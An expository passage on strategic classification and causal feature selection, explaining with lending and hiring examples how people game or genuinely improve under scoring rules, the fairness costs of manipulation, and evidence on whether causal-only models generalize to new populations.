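In the hospital examples, doctors responded to a model's predictions. Borrowers, job candidates and students can also respond, by finding out which features raise their scores and changing them. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. A person who changes only a proxy weakens its link to the cause, just as an outside intervention on P does.

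### From a published rule to a changed outcome

Suppose the lender announces that it will approve anyone who scores at least 60 out of 100. A loan is worth $500 to each applicant, and raising the score costs $50 a point. An applicant who starts at 52 can reach 60 for $400, which leaves a gain of $100, so they pay. An applicant who starts at 45 would have to spend $750, more than the loan is worth, so they don't raise their score.

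In general, a person with features x changes them to the x′ that maximizes δ × h(x′) − c(x, x′), where h is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, δ is the value of approval, and c is the cost of the change. Nobody spends more than δ. Everyone who starts between 50 and 60 ends at exactly 60, because more points would cost money without adding any benefit.

Changing a feature to get a better score may or may not change the outcome the score predicts. Loan applicants who learn the right answers to a questionnaire repay no more often than before, whereas more applicants repay if they raise their income by finding better-paid work. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) defines the improvement a rule produces as the average outcome after people respond to the rule minus the average outcome before. The rule incentivizes improvement if this difference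 is positive and gaming otherwise. Because the definition uses averages, a rule can count as incentivizing improvement even if some of the people it affects are gaming it.

Their running example is a software company that favours job candidates who contribute to open-source projects. This rule raises skill if contributing makes people better engineers, but if skilled engineers simply contribute more, it leads candidates to contribute more without becoming more skilled.

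Miller and colleagues show that knowing whether a rule uses causes or other features is not always enough to tell whether it will produce improvement or gaming, because the result also depends on the cost of changing those features. Suppose practice raises skill and skill raises a test score, and the employer looks only at the test score. Let the cost of raising practice by a and the test score by b be ½(1.25a² − 1.5ab + 1.25b²), so raising both together costs less than raising each separately. If each test point is worth 1 to candidates, their best response is to raise practice by 0.75 and the score by 1.25. Skill goes up by 0.75, even though the employer rewards only the test score, which has no effect on skill. If the cost were ½(a² + b²), candidates would raise only the test score.

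Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that doing both saves effort. In their model, practice raises skill, which raises the test score, and candidates know this. Suppose a point of practice takes as much effort as a point of test drill, and each eventually adds one point to the score. If each further point of either takes more effort than the last, candidates split their effort equally between the two. A proxy that the outcome influences can therefore be both a good predictor and a useful incentive. The lender's questionnaire could also work this way if the easiest way to get a good score were to start saving.

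### Why designing good incentives requires causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure that reliably finds rules that produce improvement can also be used to work out the directions of causation. Suppose an analyst knows that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. The analyst uses the procedure to look for a rule that raises skill when candidates can change only their contributions. If it finds one, contributions must cause skill, and if it reports that none exists, skill must cause contributions. Repeating this for every link gives all the directions of causation in the graph.

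Ordinary data on features and outcomes generally can't determine those causal directions, as the storks and birth rates showed. A procedure that designs good incentives must therefore get causal knowledge from another source, such as experiments or expertise. The proof assumes that wherever there is an arrow, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average, and it applies to procedures that work for any costs and any outcome. An employer who needs one good rule for one job might find it by luck, but couldn't tell from past records that it would work.

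Once a scoring rule is in use, people's responses to it can help show which features affect the outcome. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university where applicants' school grades and the make of car their parents drive to the visit day both predict success, but only grades affect it. If the university gives weight to cars, families rent expensive ones, the link between cars and success weakens, and the next round of training reduces the weight. If it gives weight to grades, applicants study harder and do better at university, which confirms the weight.

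This works only for features that people change. In one example from the paper, two features have true effects of 1 and 2, everyone starts at zero on both, and the first rule favours the weaker one. Everyone raises that feature, and the university learns its effect exactly. It has no data on the other feature, so a common default in regression gives it a weight of zero. Nobody then has a reason to change it, and the university never learns its effect, however often it retrains. Bechavod and colleagues fix this with a rule that puts a large weight on something untried whenever past data leave the weights undetermined. The university then learns about every feature, but in the meantime it may be scoring applicants on features that don't affect the outcome, such as their parents' cars.

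Cheating would also make the method fail. If students raise their grades by copying in exams, without learning anything, grades would appear not to matter even if they do.

Yan and colleagues extend the idea to features that affect one another. For one class of cost functions, an institution can recover the whole causal graph by rewarding each feature in turn, which takes as many rounds as there are features. The institution must already know which variables are linked, and no unobserved variable may cause two of the observed ones. Bechavod and colleagues likewise assume that whatever their model omits is unrelated to the features. Neither assumption about unobserved variables holds for a lender who can't observe financial stability.

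### When a causal-only rule makes no errors

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where one cause of the outcome is unmeasured. In its graph, X → Y ← U → P, X is a measured cause of the outcome Y, such as income. U is the unmeasured cause, and it also affects a proxy P, which the paper calls a spurious feature. People can change X or P with effort, but they can't change U.

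One of their examples is simple enough to check by hand:

- U is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- X is spread evenly between −1 and 1.
- P is spread evenly between −1 and 1 if U = 0, and between 0 and 2 if U = 1.
- The applicant repays if X + 0.5U is at least 0.

Applicants with X of at least 0 always repay, and those with X below −0.5 never do. A quarter of all applicants fall in between, in the ambiguous region, where the measured cause alone doesn't determine the outcome. They repay if U = 1 and default if U = 0.

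Before applicants change their features in response to the rule, using the proxy P makes decisions more accurate. A rule based on X alone gets at least 12.5% of applicants wrong, because it treats everyone with the same X alike. The best linear rule that uses both X and P approves applicants when X ≥ −0.224P − 0.138 and gets 7.7% wrong.

Now suppose that a loan is worth 0.5 to applicants and that changing either feature by one unit costs 1. The causal-only rule, which approves everyone with X of at least 0, now makes no errors. For applicants in the ambiguous region, raising X to 0 costs no more than the loan is worth, so they all do it and then repay regardless of U. Applicants with X below −0.5 would have to spend more than the loan is worth, so they don't change X, and the lender correctly rejects them.

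Under the rule that uses P, 16.16% of applicants get loans and then default. Nobody in this example changes P, because raising X is an easier way to reach the approval cutoff. But a high P lowers the income X an applicant needs. An applicant with P = 1 needs only X = −0.36, which isn't enough to repay if U = 0.

In their general theorem, Góis and colleagues put the approval line at the upper edge of the ambiguous region. They prove that this rule makes no errors if the budget is at least as large as the greatest distance from any point in the region to that edge. A larger budget adds no errors, because anyone else who reaches the line also becomes a good borrower. The proof assumes that X and U completely determine the outcome, that more of the measured cause never makes the outcome worse, and that a large enough increase in it guarantees a good outcome for everyone in the region.

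With smaller budgets, the proxy can still be worth using. The table compares the causal-only rule with the best linear rule the lender could design for each budget. The error rates follow from the example's equations.

| Budget | Errors, approve if X ≥ 0 | Errors, best linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 7.7% (uses P) |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 6.3% (uses P) |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 4.9% (uses P) |
| 1/3 | 4.2% | 4.2% (tie) |
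| 0.5 | 0% | 0% (ignores P) |

When the budget reaches 1/3, the best rule's weight on P jumps from about −0.17 to zero, so the best rule uses only the causal features. The theorem guarantees this only for budgets of 0.5 or more.

### The simulations

Góis and colleagues also simulated a version with a binary U, a normally distributed X, and a P equal to a multiple of U plus noise. Ordinary training methods, which follow the slope of the error, don't work here because every change to the rule also changes how people respond. The researchers instead used a grid search, in which they tried many combinations of weights, simulated the responses to each, and kept the combination with the fewest errors. They averaged the results over three datasets of 20,000 people. As the budget grew, the best rule put less and less weight on P, and eventually none.

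They then tested the rules on people with larger budgets than the lender had assumed, such as applicants who need a loan unusually badly. The causal-only rule remained optimal, and rules that used P made more errors. Similarly, in the hand-worked example, the best rule for a budget of 0.2 gets 6.3% of applicants wrong at that budget, 6.6% if the true budget is 0.5, and 10.8% if it is 1. The causal-only rule gets 7.5% wrong at a budget of 0.2 and none wrong at 0.5 or 1.

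A further test used real incomes and ages from a public credit dataset, with income as the cause and age as the proxy, and showed the same pattern. The researchers simulated U and the repayments because no dataset records what each person would have done after changing their features. The simulation also allowed applicants to change their age, whereas real applicants can only misreport it.

### Missing information and transfer error

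In most real settings, income and stability don't determine repayment completely. For this case, Góis and colleagues measure cross-entropy loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. They split the loss after people respond into three parts:

- **Missing information** is the extra loss of the best possible model on the allowed features, compared with one that could see U.
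- **Transfer error** is the extra loss of the trained model, compared with that best possible model.
- **Entropy** is the uncertainty that would remain even if the lender knew U.

A causal-only model doesn't use the information that the proxy P carries about the unmeasured cause U, so it usually has more missing information than an all-features model. Its transfer error is zero, because the link between the causal features X and repayment stays the same when people change X. An all-features model can have a large transfer error, because once people change P, it no longer predicts U as it did in the training data.

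The transfer error has no upper limit. Suppose the lender approves only applicants with a forecast repayment probability of at least 99%, and people change P until they just reach it. If half of them default, the average loss for this group is about 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives everyone a 50% chance. A stricter threshold increases the loss, because the model then gives each default a lower probability.

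The loss of the causal-only model has a limit, but a weak one. Its missing information and entropy add up to the uncertainty about repayment given X, which can be as high as 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so the model is only guaranteed to do no worse than a coin flip.

Which model performs better depends on how hard each feature is to change. In simulations with models trained before anyone responded, the all-features model did much worse when P was far easier to change than X. When X was far easier to change, people didn't change P, so it remained a good proxy and the all-features model kept a slight advantage.

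### How far the advantage of causal features extends

The zero transfer error depends on the measured cause being independent of the unmeasured one, a condition Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) state in *Causal Strategic Classification*. The condition fails for the earlier income-only model, because its weight on income includes part of the effect of stability. If applicants raise their incomes to get a loan, the model's forecasts become too high, even though it uses only a true cause.

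Increasing a causal feature can also make outcomes worse. In one experiment with spam data, Horowitz and Rosenfeld made a causal feature helpful within the range of the training data and harmful beyond it. A model that accounted for users' responses but treated their outcomes as fixed led users to increase the feature too far, and 7.2% of them went from a good outcome to a bad one. Góis and colleagues assume that this cannot happen.

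Horowitz and Rosenfeld also propose a method that keeps the proxies but treats them differently from the causal features. It estimates what each person's proxies were before the person responded to the model, uses those estimates as evidence about U, and predicts how the outcome will change when the person changes a causal feature. They tested it over ten rounds of retraining on spam and card-fraud data, with simulated responses and with outcomes generated by a model fitted to the real ones. On card fraud it reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for ordinary training and 78.4% for the model that treated outcomes as fixed. A model retrained on causal features alone improved much less over the ten rounds.

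The method depends on knowing which features are causal, but accuracy fell only slowly as the researchers mislabelled more features. It fell quickly when they discarded the same features instead. This weakens the case for a causal-only model when the lender can retrain and can estimate how people will respond. A lender who can train only once and can't predict the response has more reason to prefer a causal-only model.

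The more accurate method also left users worse off on average. On card fraud, average welfare (the value of a favourable decision minus the cost of getting it) was 0.25 under ordinary training and −0.48 under the new method. Welfare was lower even though more users ended up with good outcomes, because the cost of getting them was high.

Góis and colleagues consider the same question over a longer term. In the hand-worked example with a budget of 0.5, 87.25% of applicants get a loan under the rule that uses P, and 75% under the causal-only rule. Applicants who care only about approval prefer the rule that uses P. But defaulting also harms borrowers. Once that harm exceeds about 0.43, they are better off on average under the causal-only rule, even though a loan that ends in default would still leave them slightly ahead.

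### Who pays when groups have different budgets

An average can hide which applicants bear the cost of changing their features. Half of the applicants who raise their income under the causal-only rule have U = 1 and would have repaid anyway. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost to good borrowers of getting approved. It proves that when outcomes are fixed, an institution can improve on the accuracy of a rule that ignores gaming only by raising its threshold, which increases the burden.

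The social gap is the difference in burden between two groups. If every change costs group b κ times as much as group a, and good borrowers in both groups start with the same features, the gap is κ − 1 times the burden on group a. For example, if κ = 2 and a threshold costs good borrowers in group a $40 on average, it costs those in group b $80, so the gap is $40. Raising the threshold until good borrowers in group a pay $100 on average widens the gap to $100.

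A gap between groups can also arise when raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Black borrowers who repaid therefore tend to need more points to reach a lender's threshold, and a higher threshold widens the gap. The difficulty of gaining a point is an assumption, since the data don't show anyone changing their score.

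Unequal costs also produce errors that no single threshold can remove. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that the institution's best rule wrongly accepts some people from the low-cost group, wrongly rejects some from the high-cost group, or does both. The loan worth $500 is an example if we assume that the applicants who will repay are those who start at 60 or more. A point costs $50 in group a and $100 in group b, so members of group a can gain 10 points and members of group b only 5.

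| Threshold | Group a: accepted from | Group b: accepted from | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 55 | 60 | Accepts bad borrowers in a |
| 67 | 57 | 62 | Both kinds |
| 70 | 60 | 65 | Rejects good borrowers in b |

Hu and colleagues show that a subsidy meant to help group b can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender uses the threshold of 65 and then pays part of group b's costs, so that each point costs its members $62.50. They can now gain 8 points, and the lender raises the threshold to 68 to keep out bad borrowers. The same members of group b get loans as before, but none of them pays less and nearly all who start below 68 pay more. Someone who starts at 64 used to pay $100 and now pays $250. In group a, some applicants lose their loans and others pay up to $150 more. Only the lender gains, because it makes fewer bad loans.

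These results assume that people change their features but not their outcomes. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this case as the main focus of existing work on strategic classification. Letting people improve their outcomes as well reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example from Góis and colleagues, suppose group a has a budget of 0.5 and group b, whose costs are twice as high, effectively has 0.25. The causal-only rule makes no errors in group a, but in group b it misclassifies 6.25% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

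Even when two people find it equally hard to change their features, the gap between them can grow. With the original threshold of 60, an applicant in group a who starts at 51 moves up to 60, while one who starts at 49 stays there, so a gap of 2 points becomes 11. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that any fixed threshold violates individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment.

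Equalizing selection rates may not reduce the burden on a disadvantaged group. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) points out that the burden depends on how far the group's rejected members are from the threshold, which a selection rate doesn't measure. A separate, lower threshold for that group can reduce the burden, but Hu and colleagues note that institutions can rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially when a protected attribute defines the groups.

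## Do models restricted to causal features work better in new populations?

A model often has to work on people who differ from those in its training data, as when a lender opens branches in another region or a hospital buys a model that another hospital built. Machine learning researchers call each population a domain. Many of them have expected models that use only causal features to do best in new domains, because a cause should keep producing its effect in every population, while a correlation may hold in only one.

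### What the theory promises

In the earlier lending model, Y := X + U + n, income (X) and financial stability (U) both raise repayment (Y). Suppose for now that the lender can record U. The forecast X + U then has a mean squared error of 1, the variance of n, in every region where the equation for Y stays the same, even if incomes and stability differ. Any other weights give a larger error in some possible region. For example, the forecast 1.1X + U has an error of 1 plus 0.01 times the average of X², which has no upper limit if incomes in a new region can be arbitrarily high.

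*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) states the general result that, under two conditions, the causal predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error (its error in the population where it performs worst). The features must include every direct cause of the outcome, and the new population must differ only through interventions on the features, which do not change the equation that determines the outcome.

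In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues assume only that some subset of the features predicts the outcome in the same way in every population. They prove that using this subset is optimal if an adversary chooses the next population. The subset can include features that aren't causes, such as a symptom that the disease produces in the same way everywhere.

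Both results concern the worst case. A predictor can have better worst-case performance than the alternatives and still be less accurate than they are in every population a lender is likely to encounter.

### What an unmeasured cause breaks

If the lender can't observe stability, the features no longer include every direct cause. The lender can only estimate how repayment depends on income, averaged over the levels of stability that go with each income:

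P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X), summed over the values u.

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain why models fail in new populations. The first factor describes how income and stability produce repayment, and it can be the same everywhere. The second describes who earns what, and it can differ between regions.

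In the postcode example, stable applicants repay at a rate of 0.9 and unstable ones at 0.5. High earners therefore repay at a rate of 0.82 in a region where 80% of them are stable, but at 0.70 in a region where only half are. Researchers call this a concept shift, meaning a change in how the outcome depends on the features. It occurs here even though income and stability have the same effects on repayment in both regions.

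Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that forecasting with the true effect of income, Ŷ = X, can still have the smallest worst-case error when a cause is hidden. It does if the possible changes include one that cuts the link between the features and the hidden cause or, for linear models, if the features can shift without limit in every direction. Ordinary training on income gives Ŷ = 1.5X, because income is also a proxy for stability, and that forecast has no such guarantee. To find the true effect, the lender would need something more, such as an experiment or an instrumental variable (one that affects income but has no other connection to repayment).

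The next table shows the mean squared error of three forecasts when everyone's income rises and their stability stays the same. The third forecast also uses the questionnaire, a proxy for stability whose error variance is 1.

| Rise in everyone's income | True effect only (X) | Trained on income (1.5X) | Trained on income and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.51 |
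| 2 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.16 |

The forecast that uses only the true effect never gets worse, but it starts out much less accurate than the forecast with the questionnaire. It becomes more accurate only when incomes rise by more than 2.65 standard deviations. If incomes follow a bell curve, a rise of that size would move an average earner above 99% of applicants in the old region.

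Christiansen and colleagues show that a non-causal forecast can beat one based on the true causal effect when changes stay within known limits, but can do worse once they exceed those limits. A lender might therefore hesitate to assume that shifts will be mild. If it expected incomes to rise by at most 2, it would choose the forecast with the questionnaire, but that forecast would do worse than the causal one if incomes rose by 3.

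### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some populations and tested them on another, such as a different region, insurance type or group of schools.

They sorted the features by hand, using published research and a doctor's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider set, the "arguably causal" features, also included features with a plausible but uncertain effect on the outcome and features that the outcome might affect in return. In the income task, education is arguably causal because schooling raises earnings but people also need money to pay for college.

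Two of the tasks show how different the stakes can be:

| | Income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Earns at least $56,000 | Has a diabetes diagnosis |
| New population | New England | Different racial groups |
| Causal features | 4 (age, sex, race, birthplace) | 4 (education, past smoking, sex, marital status) |
| Arguably causal features | 15 | 17 |
| All features | 23 | 25 |
| Range of accuracies plotted for the new population | About 60% to 80% | About 82.5% to 83.5% |

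The models with all features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the training population and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the causal features came last. The choice of features changed accuracy by many percentage points in the income task, but by only about one point in the diabetes task. Even the best diabetes models barely beat a rule that predicts no diabetes for everyone. Their accuracy in the new population reached only about 56% when people with and without diabetes were weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

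Restricting models to causal features also failed to reduce the drop in accuracy between populations. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller for models that used all features. The models restricted to causal features had a clearly smaller drop only when predicting deaths in hospital. In that task they predicted survival for nearly everyone, so changes in the features had little effect on their accuracy.

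In five tasks, some features were probably effects of the outcome, as high blood pressure and high cholesterol can be effects of diabetes. Models using only these features predicted no better than always choosing the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new population. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new population in all five tasks. One possible reason is that a weak symptom rarely changes a prediction by itself but can do so when the other features make both outcomes about equally likely.

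Nastl and Hardt also removed the other non-causal features one at a time. Accuracy in predicting income in New England fell significantly without marital status, insurance through an employer or the year of the survey. Opinions on abortion and gun control helped predict who votes, and knowing the hospital helped predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nastl and Hardt suggest that such features indicate economic and social circumstances that the data don't include. If so, proxies for unmeasured causes remained useful in the new populations.

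The result doesn't depend on a few debatable labels of which features are causal. In 14 of the tasks, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random sets of features, and none beat the full set except in a task about predicting whether students answer online exercises correctly. In that task, accuracy at new schools improved when the model wasn't given the skill each exercise tests. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

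Algorithms did no better than people at choosing the features. Causal discovery programs, which try to infer causes from data, usually returned no causes. For unemployment, one program returned being born in South Dakota as the only cause. Models trained with five methods designed to find stable relationships were never more accurate in new populations than ordinary models using the arguably causal features.

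Nastl and Hardt point out that these tests don't refute the theory, because its conditions probably weren't met. Their strict rule for causal features selected only 5 of the 7,491 features in the hospital death task, and those 5 are unlikely to include every direct cause. In seven tasks, the causal models did little beyond predicting the more common answer. The effects of the causes may also vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes seem to have helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California.

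Nastl and Hardt offer a simple reason why models using all features might predict better in new populations than models restricted to causal ones. If populations differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best forecast for each combination is the same everywhere. A model close to the best forecast in one population will then be close to it in the others, and adding features makes the best forecast more accurate.

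### The objection that the causal features shifted most

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest performance gaps between models using causal features and models using all features. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots to compare how much each feature's link to the outcome changed across populations. Many of the links that changed most involved features labelled causal or arguably causal. These features included race and birthplace in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision or thinking in a task about public health insurance. The links for many non-causal features hardly changed.

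True causal mechanisms should stay the same, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. The formula for P(Y | X) supports the second possibility. Birthplace may well affect income, but its association with schooling or family wealth will differ between New England and the South.

Critics of the study object that it didn't check whether features were stable before treating them as causal. But this check requires outcomes from several populations, which a lender entering its first new region doesn't have. It also tests for stability rather than causation, so a stable proxy would pass.

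Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation to show when causal features do win. The outcome follows

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features that they call non-causal, and s is 1 in the training data. If s is also 1 in the new population, the model with all features is more accurate. If s changes to −1, the model with x alone is more accurate.

With a = 1, a single feature r with b = 1, and a variance of 1 for x, r and the noise, the all-features model learns the forecast x + r. Its error rises from 1 to 5 when the sign of b changes, while the model with x alone has an error of 2 in both cases.

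But r appears in the equation for y, so changing r changes the outcome, which makes r a cause on the usual definition. The change of sign alters the mechanism that produces the outcome, and the theory assumes that this mechanism never changes. The simulation therefore shows that a model predicts less accurately when it relies on a feature whose coefficient changes sign, whether or not that feature is a cause. If the coefficient a changed sign instead, the error would be 6 for the model with x alone and 5 for the model with both features.

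The conclusion still holds with a real proxy. Let y = x + U + noise, where the model sees r = s × U + error instead of U, and each variable again has a variance of 1. Changing s from 1 to −1 reverses the link between the proxy and its cause but leaves the outcome's mechanism intact. The all-features model, fitted while s = 1, gives r a weight of 0.5. Its mean squared error rises from 1.5 to 3.5 after the change, while the error for x alone stays at 2.

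### The explanation from hidden confounding

*When Shift Happens* offers a different explanation for the results on real data. It argues that populations differ mainly in an unmeasured common cause of the features and the outcome, and that non-causal features help because they carry information about this cause.

A version of Simpson's paradox shows the problem. Suppose that within each of three regions, repayment rises by one point for each additional point of income. The regions have average incomes of 0, 2 and 4, but average repayments of 0, −2 and −4, because stability is much lower in the regions with higher incomes. If each region has the same number of applicants and an income variance of 1, a model trained on the pooled data gives income a weight of −0.45, so it predicts that people who earn more repay less, although the opposite is true in every region.

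The paper's simulation shows the same pattern. Methods designed for new populations got the direction of the relationship with income wrong, as ordinary regression did. Adding summaries of each region's incomes, such as the average, corrected the direction. In the three-region example, a model with both income and the regional average gives them weights of 1 and −2, respectively. Adding a proxy for the hidden cause further improved the forecasts in the simulation.

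The paper's main theoretical tool is a decomposition of predictive information, I(Y; Ŷ), the number of bits that the forecast reveals about the outcome. With E for the population a person belongs to and φ for the features as the model represents them, it equals:

- I(φ; Y | E), what the features reveal about the outcome within a population
- − ½ I(φ; E | Y), how much the features differ between populations among people with the same outcome
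- + ½ I(Y; E), how much the outcome differs between populations
- + ½ I(φ; E), how much the features differ between populations
- − ½ I(Y; E | φ), the concept shift
- − I(φ; Y | Ŷ), what the features reveal about the outcome that the forecast fails to use

This equation is always true because it only rearranges definitions. The paper also claims that the four middle terms cancel if a hidden confounder affects both the features and the outcome, and the features either all cause the outcome or all result from it. Training should then aim for the best prediction within each population rather than a single rule that suits them all.

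The middle terms don't always cancel. Suppose two regions have equal populations. Everyone in one is stable, earns a high income and repays, while everyone in the other is unstable, earns little and defaults. Income provides 1 bit of information about repayment across the two regions combined but none within either region, so the middle terms add up to 1 bit.

The claim about proxies is easier to defend. These are features that help to predict the outcome but are neither causes nor effects of it. The paper argues that adding them increases the information within each population and reduces the concept shift. In the lending example, a lender with a good proxy for stability can see that high earners in the new region are less stable than those in the old one, so the forecast changes accordingly. The paper's causal graph makes the important assumption that populations differ only in the hidden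 cause, so the proxy measures that cause equally well everywhere.

The experiments on real data used the same three sets of features as Nastl and Hardt. The table gives average accuracy in new populations for five training methods. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and the neural network are standard methods. The other three are designed to make a model reliable across populations. Group DRO minimizes error in the training population where it is highest, IRM learns features for which the same classifier is best in every training population, and VREX penalizes differences in error between training populations.

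| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The causal features performed worst with every method, but using all features performed best only with XGBoost and IRM. For XGBoost, moving from causal to arguably causal features added 6.8 points, and adding the remaining features gained only 0.3. Most of the improvement came from features that may well be causes, such as education and occupation. These results are much stronger evidence against choosing causes very strictly than for adding pure proxies.

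The direct evidence for hidden confounding is weaker. *When Shift Happens* measures the concept shift in eight datasets and reports values between 1.9 and 2.1 for seven of them. This quantity can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so the estimates must be too high. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model, what the hidden confounders might be. For a task about who receives food stamps, the paper's example is each state's economic policy, which is plausible but unmeasured.

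XGBoost's advantage may be due as much to the method as to the features. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) note that boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, handles hidden confounding shifts better than existing methods designed for new populations. One of the explanations they list is that boosting does some feature selection itself.

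### The cost of extra features in limited data

Leaving out features can also help when nothing changes between training and use. Every extra weight a model has to estimate adds a little error, even if the feature is useless.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) studied how much this matters. The Markov boundary of an outcome is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. It consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Because it includes effects as well as causes, a model restricted to it can still use symptoms.

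For ordinary linear regression with p features and N training cases, under standard assumptions, the expected error is the noise variance times 1 + p / (N − p − 1). With 1,000 cases and 400 features, the expected error is 1.67 times the noise variance. If only 40 of the features belong to the boundary, a model restricted to them has an expected error of 1.04 times the noise variance. With a million cases, the two errors would be almost equal.

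Wan and colleagues tested six methods on 3,450 simulated tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 cases. Giving a model the true boundary reduced typical error by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights, and by 12% for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It reduced XGBoost's error by only 4%, since XGBoost already ignores many useless features. This fits the tests on real data, where using every feature did not make XGBoost's predictions worse.

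In practice, analysts have to estimate the true boundary. Wan and colleagues tried three programs that do this, and the selected features rarely beat the full set. One program finished fewer than 10% of the tasks with 80 features and none of those with 100. With 200 features, another program's selection beat the full set in 98.9% of tasks for ridge regression but only 37.4% for TabPFN.

The programs tended to leave out too many features. Wan and colleagues found that omitting a feature that belongs to the boundary always did more harm than adding one that doesn't. More data reduces the harm from a redundant feature but cannot replace the information in a missing one. An analyst who is unsure about a feature therefore has some reason to keep it, if the population stays the same.

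The definition of the boundary assumes that the features include every common cause. If a cause is hidden, the smallest sufficient set can become much larger. Suppose repayment depends only on stability and noise, and the lender has k questionnaires with independent errors, each with a reliability of one half. The lowest possible error is 1 + 1 / (k + 1), which is 1.50 with one questionnaire, 1.33 with two and 1.25 with three. Each questionnaire lowers the error, so none is redundant, although all of them would be if stability were recorded. This may be another reason why large sets of features did so well on real data, where many of the causes were missing.

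### When a proxy helps in a new population

The effect of a proxy depends mostly on how the new population differs from the training population. The next table returns to the lending example with income and stability, and compares a model trained on income alone with one that also uses the questionnaire.

| Change in the new region | Error, income only | Error, income and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
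| None | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| Average stability is 1 point lower | 2.75 | 1.76 |
| Questionnaire scores are 1 point higher for the same stability | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Questionnaire scores are 3 points higher for the same stability | 1.75 | 3.08 |

When stability falls, the questionnaire is more useful than it was in the original population. Scores fall too, so the forecast moves in the right direction, while the income-only model's forecast stays the same. When the questionnaire changes but stability doesn't, using the scores adds error to the forecast. Including them is still better than leaving them out as long as they have drifted by no more than 1.32 points, because the information they provide about individual applicants outweighs the added error.

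Restricting the model to causes protects the lender only against changes in the proxy. If the hidden cause changes, the restricted model lacks the feature that could have signalled it. The simulation with a real proxy and the paper's theory of hidden confounding don't conflict, because the simulation reverses the link between U and the proxy, while the theory holds it fixed.

Marital status and survey year seem to have kept their meaning across American regions, but hospital measurements can lose theirs suddenly when the way they are recorded changes. Nastl and Hardt describe how researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its information system, which altered how it recorded measurements, and models using the raw records became much less accurate. Models that grouped different recordings of the same bodily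 quantity largely kept their accuracy. Those groups were still proxies for how ill a patient was, but they depended less on the software.

A lender may not know in advance what will differ in a new region, but a few repaid and defaulted loans from there can help it choose a model. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out how many examples from the new population are needed for linear models. In their example, doctors predict skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms in a population with a different skin tone. One group of symptoms looks different in that population, and the other might. The doctors can train one model on the causes alone and another that adds the second group of symptoms, then use data from a few patients in the new population to choose between them.

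The number of local cases needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the difference between the two models' errors. In the lending table, the errors differ by 1.33 when the questionnaire has drifted by 3 points and by 0.14 when it has drifted by 1 point, so the smaller drift requires about ten times as many loans. With simple cross-validation, in which the lender picks the model with the lower error on the local loans, the smaller drift may require more than 90 times as many loans as the larger one. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably pick the better model with far fewer cases than their own method needs. If a lender has too few loans to tell the models apart at the smaller drift, choosing the wrong one would increase its error by only 0.14.

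## How does a proxy make a model's errors differ between groups?

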